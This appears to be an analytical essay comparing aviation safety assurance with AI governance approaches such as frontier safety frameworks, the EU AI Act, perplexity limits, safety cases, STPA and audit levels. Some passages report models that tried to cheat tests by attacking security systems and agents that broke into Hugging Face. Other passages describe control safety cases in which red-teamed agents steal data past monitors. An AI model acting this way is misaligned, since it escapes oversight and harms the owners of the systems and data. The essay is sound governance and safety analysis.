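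To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but finding no attempts in testing does not prove that the true rate is zero.

#### How much protection is enough?

An AI developer whose model passes a threshold gets a much vaguer instruction than an aircraft manufacturer that classes a failure as catastrophic, which gets a probability limit and a level with 71 software objectives. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the framework's safeguards against misuse but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's management decides, advised by an internal group of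 the company's leaders.

Developers can reply that nobody knows enough about protecting such models to write 71 useful objectives, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to leave room for judgment, but a weaker reason to let the company that wants to sell the model make that judgment.

The companies also write the thresholds and can change them, whereas Boeing could not have rewritten section 25.1309 when the 737 MAX had trouble meeting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its models were approaching the highest level. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had sensible reasons for a revision, since its monitoring had not covered all training runs and tests with tools.

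#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first framework was closer to aviation's approach. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the framework paired each level of capability with required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place in time. Under a 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic could release a model that had passed a threshold once it had applied the ASL-3 protections and confirmed that the model did not need stronger ones.

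In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, although it had not confirmed this. This was a cautious choice, like a supplier's decision to build to level A. But according to Anthropic's version history, the company had revised the policy earlier that month to exclude more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

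Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened the link between levels and protections. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it relies more on published risk reports, some with external review. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. The argument has some force, but the change means that a test result no longer determines what Anthropic must do.

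Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Since April 2026 it has also included "tracked" levels in some areas, apparently for less extreme abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework relies on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

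These weaknesses are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 explain how the company may update its policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development. Seven discuss capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance in a test. Without it, a developer may conclude that a model is below a threshold when a poor scaffold merely lowered its score.

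#### The cost of assuming the worst

A threshold treats every use of a model as if it could be dangerous, which slows development and requires more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some examples. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

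Safeguards can also disrupt customers' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this could include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Suppose customers run 10 million tasks a day, ten of which are real attacks, and a monitor catches all ten but also stops one in every 1,000 harmless tasks. It would interrupt about 10,000 harmless tasks a day, or 1,000 for every attack. A company that uses the model only to draft emails would face these interruptions too, even though its own hazard assessment gives no reason for them.

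OpenAI responds by adjusting the monitors over time and giving vetted security workers wider access. This partly returns to judging each use, because the restrictions then depend on who the user is and what they want to do. The rating itself stays the same when a customer changes its product, but OpenAI has to reconsider it when the model changes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places one set of duties on developers of general-purpose models and another on providers of AI systems intended for high-risk uses.

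All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model for regulators and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, though some open-source models are exempt from these two duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

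The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this number for a language model as

6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where parameters are mostly the model's weights and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line if it is dangerous for other reasons.

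The Act's rules for high-risk uses instead depend on a system's intended function, as aviation's do. The Act lists sensitive purposes, including the triage of emergency patients, and requires providers of systems for those purposes to manage risks, check their data, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. But it classes a use only as high-risk or not, and the list can miss severe hazards. An agent that maintains an ambulance service's servers neither ranks patients nor dispatches ambulances, so it might fall outside the list even though a mistake could kill several people.

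#### Who is responsible when the use changes?

A hospital software company that builds a triage product on a general-purpose model is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the Act's duties for that system. The model's developer must give the company enough information to do so. A company also becomes the provider if it turns an AI system sold for answering general questions into a triage tool. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

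Retraining can also shift responsibility for the model itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it retrains the model with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. Most companies use far less, so they will not take on a model provider's duties. However, even modest fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard that the original developer tested.

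#### The Code of Practice and the dates

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the model duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer defines its own risk tiers, explains which safeguards each tier needs and justifies accepting the remaining risk. The law thus relies heavily on companies' own thresholds, but gives regulators a way to question them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company's practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on frontier AI.

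The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's duties for most high-risk uses were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under that timetable, the model a triage company builds on could be regulated well before the company's own duties begin.

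#### Is computation a good trigger?

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so those models would apparently fall outside its definition.

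Any fixed number will also become outdated. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 10²⁴ in two years. The presumption would no longer apply to it, even though its abilities would be the same.

Defenders of the threshold can point out that developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, so crossing it can't surprise them. The amount of computation is also easier to audit than a test score. This makes the threshold a reasonable way to decide which models regulators should examine first. However, some developers of fairly harmless large models must do extra work or argue for an exemption, and regulators won't examine a dangerous small model until someone notices it.

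### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They based the limits on a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested eight days earlier.

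Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model does this. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *q*, its "surprise" is −ln *q*. The average surprise over text that the model has not seen is its loss, *L*, and its perplexity is

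e^L.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit would be a value that labs agree not to go below. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

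The measure is attractive for a model without a product because nobody has to list the model's uses, and the developer can calculate it before adding tools or a scaffold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR who considers it a much better basis for limits than computation because it also captures improvements in efficiency.

#### What the score misses

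Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can game it, and that a limit on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had improved little on GPT-4's perplexity after almost three years. In that time OpenAI had gone from a chatbot to models that reason through long problems, mostly through training done after the models had learned to predict text. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of this progress.

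Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of the gap using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicted each model's score on a general index of capabilities from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, while the best open models gained 13.3. At those rates, two years under a perplexity limit would bring about 14 points of progress instead of 27. If these results apply to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. They may not apply, because a company that could no longer improve its models' predictions would put more effort into everything else.

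The score could be easy to game. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives real text containing a Z a probability of zero. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

Even within one test, perplexity can rank models in a surprising order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that it does not always favor the more accurate model. Suppose a model predicts nine of ten tokens correctly with 99 percent confidence, but gives the correct tenth token a probability of only 0.1 percent. Its loss is

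(9 × 0.01 + 6.91) / 10 = 0.70.

Another model predicts only eight tokens correctly, each with 60 percent confidence, and gives the correct token a probability of 30 percent in the other two cases. Its loss is 0.65, so it has the better score despite making twice as many mistakes.

#### Is an imperfect limit worth having?

Supporters do not claim that perplexity is sufficient. Pachocki suggested combining it with other measurements, and Mowshowitz considers it one useful measure among several. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In that arrangement, labs would use the score to decide when to stop and check for safety.

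The more serious gap is in enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen if a lab did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismisses the proposal as an elaborate way of saying "there are no limits".

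A limit would also hold back useful work, including the medical research that Altman and Brockman give as a reason to build better AI. They reply that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that shared limits would keep careful labs from falling behind. OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. But an agreement would spread the burden fairly only if every leading lab joined.

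### Safety cases and STPA

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Unlike a threshold, it includes the deployment in its claim. Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal body to approve a safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) works through the example of a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to argue that the agent will not steal sensitive information. A "red team" builds a version of the model that deliberately tries to steal data, and tests it against the company's monitors in an environment that resembles the real one. The argument therefore does not assume that the agent is well behaved.

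The argument then depends on three claims:

- The red team got the model to steal as well as it can.
- The monitors work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The company was cautious when it used the test results to predict the risk of theft in real use.

A reviewer can challenge each specific claim. If the company gives the agent a new tool, the red team's results may no longer represent its abilities. If the company moves the agent to a different network, the monitors may detect less of its activity. The case therefore has to be revised when the use changes, even if the model stays the same.

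Suppose the red team fails in all of 300 attempts. The company can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of attempts would succeed. If the agent performs 10,000 tasks a year and tries to steal data in every one, it could still succeed up to 100 times. To claim fewer thefts, the company needs many more tests or an argument that the agent rarely tries. Assuming that the agent always tries protects the company from underestimating how often it does, but can make even a fairly good monitor look inadequate.

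#### Starting from losses

A safety case can only cover hazards its writers have thought of. Mylius (2025) therefore applied STPA, the method that an MIT report had tried on aircraft wheel brakes, to Korbak and colleagues' scenario. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* begins with the losses to prevent and a diagram of who controls what, then looks for unsafe control actions and their causes.

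To see how this works, take one control action, pausing an agent, and one loss, the theft of data. These questions are an illustration and do not come from the study:

| How the action could be unsafe | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Nobody pauses the agent when they should | Could the agent send data through a channel that the monitor cannot see? |
| Someone pauses it when they should not | Would this leave a security update half installed? |
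| The pause comes too late | Could the theft be over before anyone responds? |
| The pause ends too soon | Could someone restart the agent without finding the cause? |

The question about timing applies to the monitoring that OpenAI described for its research runs in August. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing suspicious activity, then gave staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An analyst would ask what an agent could do in that hour, because even a perfectly accurate monitor could be too slow.

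Mylius found that STPA identified causes that less structured methods might miss. However, STPA does not determine how much work each problem deserves, and an analyst who leaves a person or a channel out of the control diagram may miss the hazards that involve them. Mylius recommends using STPA in addition to thresholds and model tests, and suggests that language models could do part of the work.

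The main danger of a safety case is that its writers look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, as the Nimrod review showed. Supporters answer that writing the argument down at least lets outsiders see its assumptions, but this is convincing only if outsiders can read the case and prevent a release. At Google DeepMind, an internal body approves the case.

### Assurance levels for audits

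*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety and security claims, and that each audit have an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

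An AAL grades how much confidence an audit can justify, not the hazard, though its name makes it easy to confuse with a development assurance level. An auditor could reach AAL-4 and conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous, while a harmless model might have had only an AAL-1 audit. An AAL is closer to aviation's achieved level than to its required level, but it describes the auditor's work instead of the developer's.

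Someone still has to decide which AAL a company needs. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This roughly accounts for hazard, but the level is set for the company, so a developer would need the same audit whether its customers ran hospitals or cinemas.

Without audit grades, a company could call a week of interviews an audit, and nobody outside could tell it from a thorough investigation. But customers could mistake a high AAL for a safety rating, as they already do with "level A" displays. Publishing the auditor's conclusion next to the level would reduce that risk. Demanding the highest level everywhere would also use up scarce experts and expose trade secrets to more people.

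### Comparison with aviation

The table compares the methods with the one used for aircraft. The AI Act has two rows because its duties for models and for uses have different triggers.

| Method | Trigger | Unit assessed | Unknown uses | Misuse | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation levels | Worst effect of a failure | Function, then its systems and items | No required level; suppliers may assume one | Left to separate security standards | When the aircraft or the component's use changes |
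| Capability thresholds | A dangerous ability | Model and its safeguards | Treated as potentially dangerous | Central | When the model or its abilities change |
| AI Act, models | General-purpose model; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Model | Covered by general duties | Included in systemic risk | During the model's life and after major retraining |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Listed purpose | AI system | Not covered until someone intends a listed use | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | When the purpose or system changes substantially |
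| Perplexity limits | Score at predicting text | Model before later training | Ignored | Only through the safeguards required at each limit | At each new limit |
| Safety cases | A proposed deployment | System in a stated setting | Outside the claim | Included if the argument covers it | When an assumption changes |
| STPA | A loss that people want to prevent | People, software and machines that control one another | Need a new control diagram | Can be included | When the control structure changes |
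| AI Assurance Levels | A company's safety claims | Company, its systems and its practices | Depends on the claims | Depends on the claims | At the next audit, or continuously at AAL-4 |

Several of these methods can apply to one product. If a European hospital company built its triage tool on Astra, OpenAI's threshold would govern the protections against hacking, the AI Act would require OpenAI to describe the model's limits, and the hospital company would have to manage the risk of a missed heart attack. OpenAI's Critical rating would not help the company much with that risk, because the rating concerns the model's ability to break into computers, and a model can be excellent at that and still misjudge a patient.
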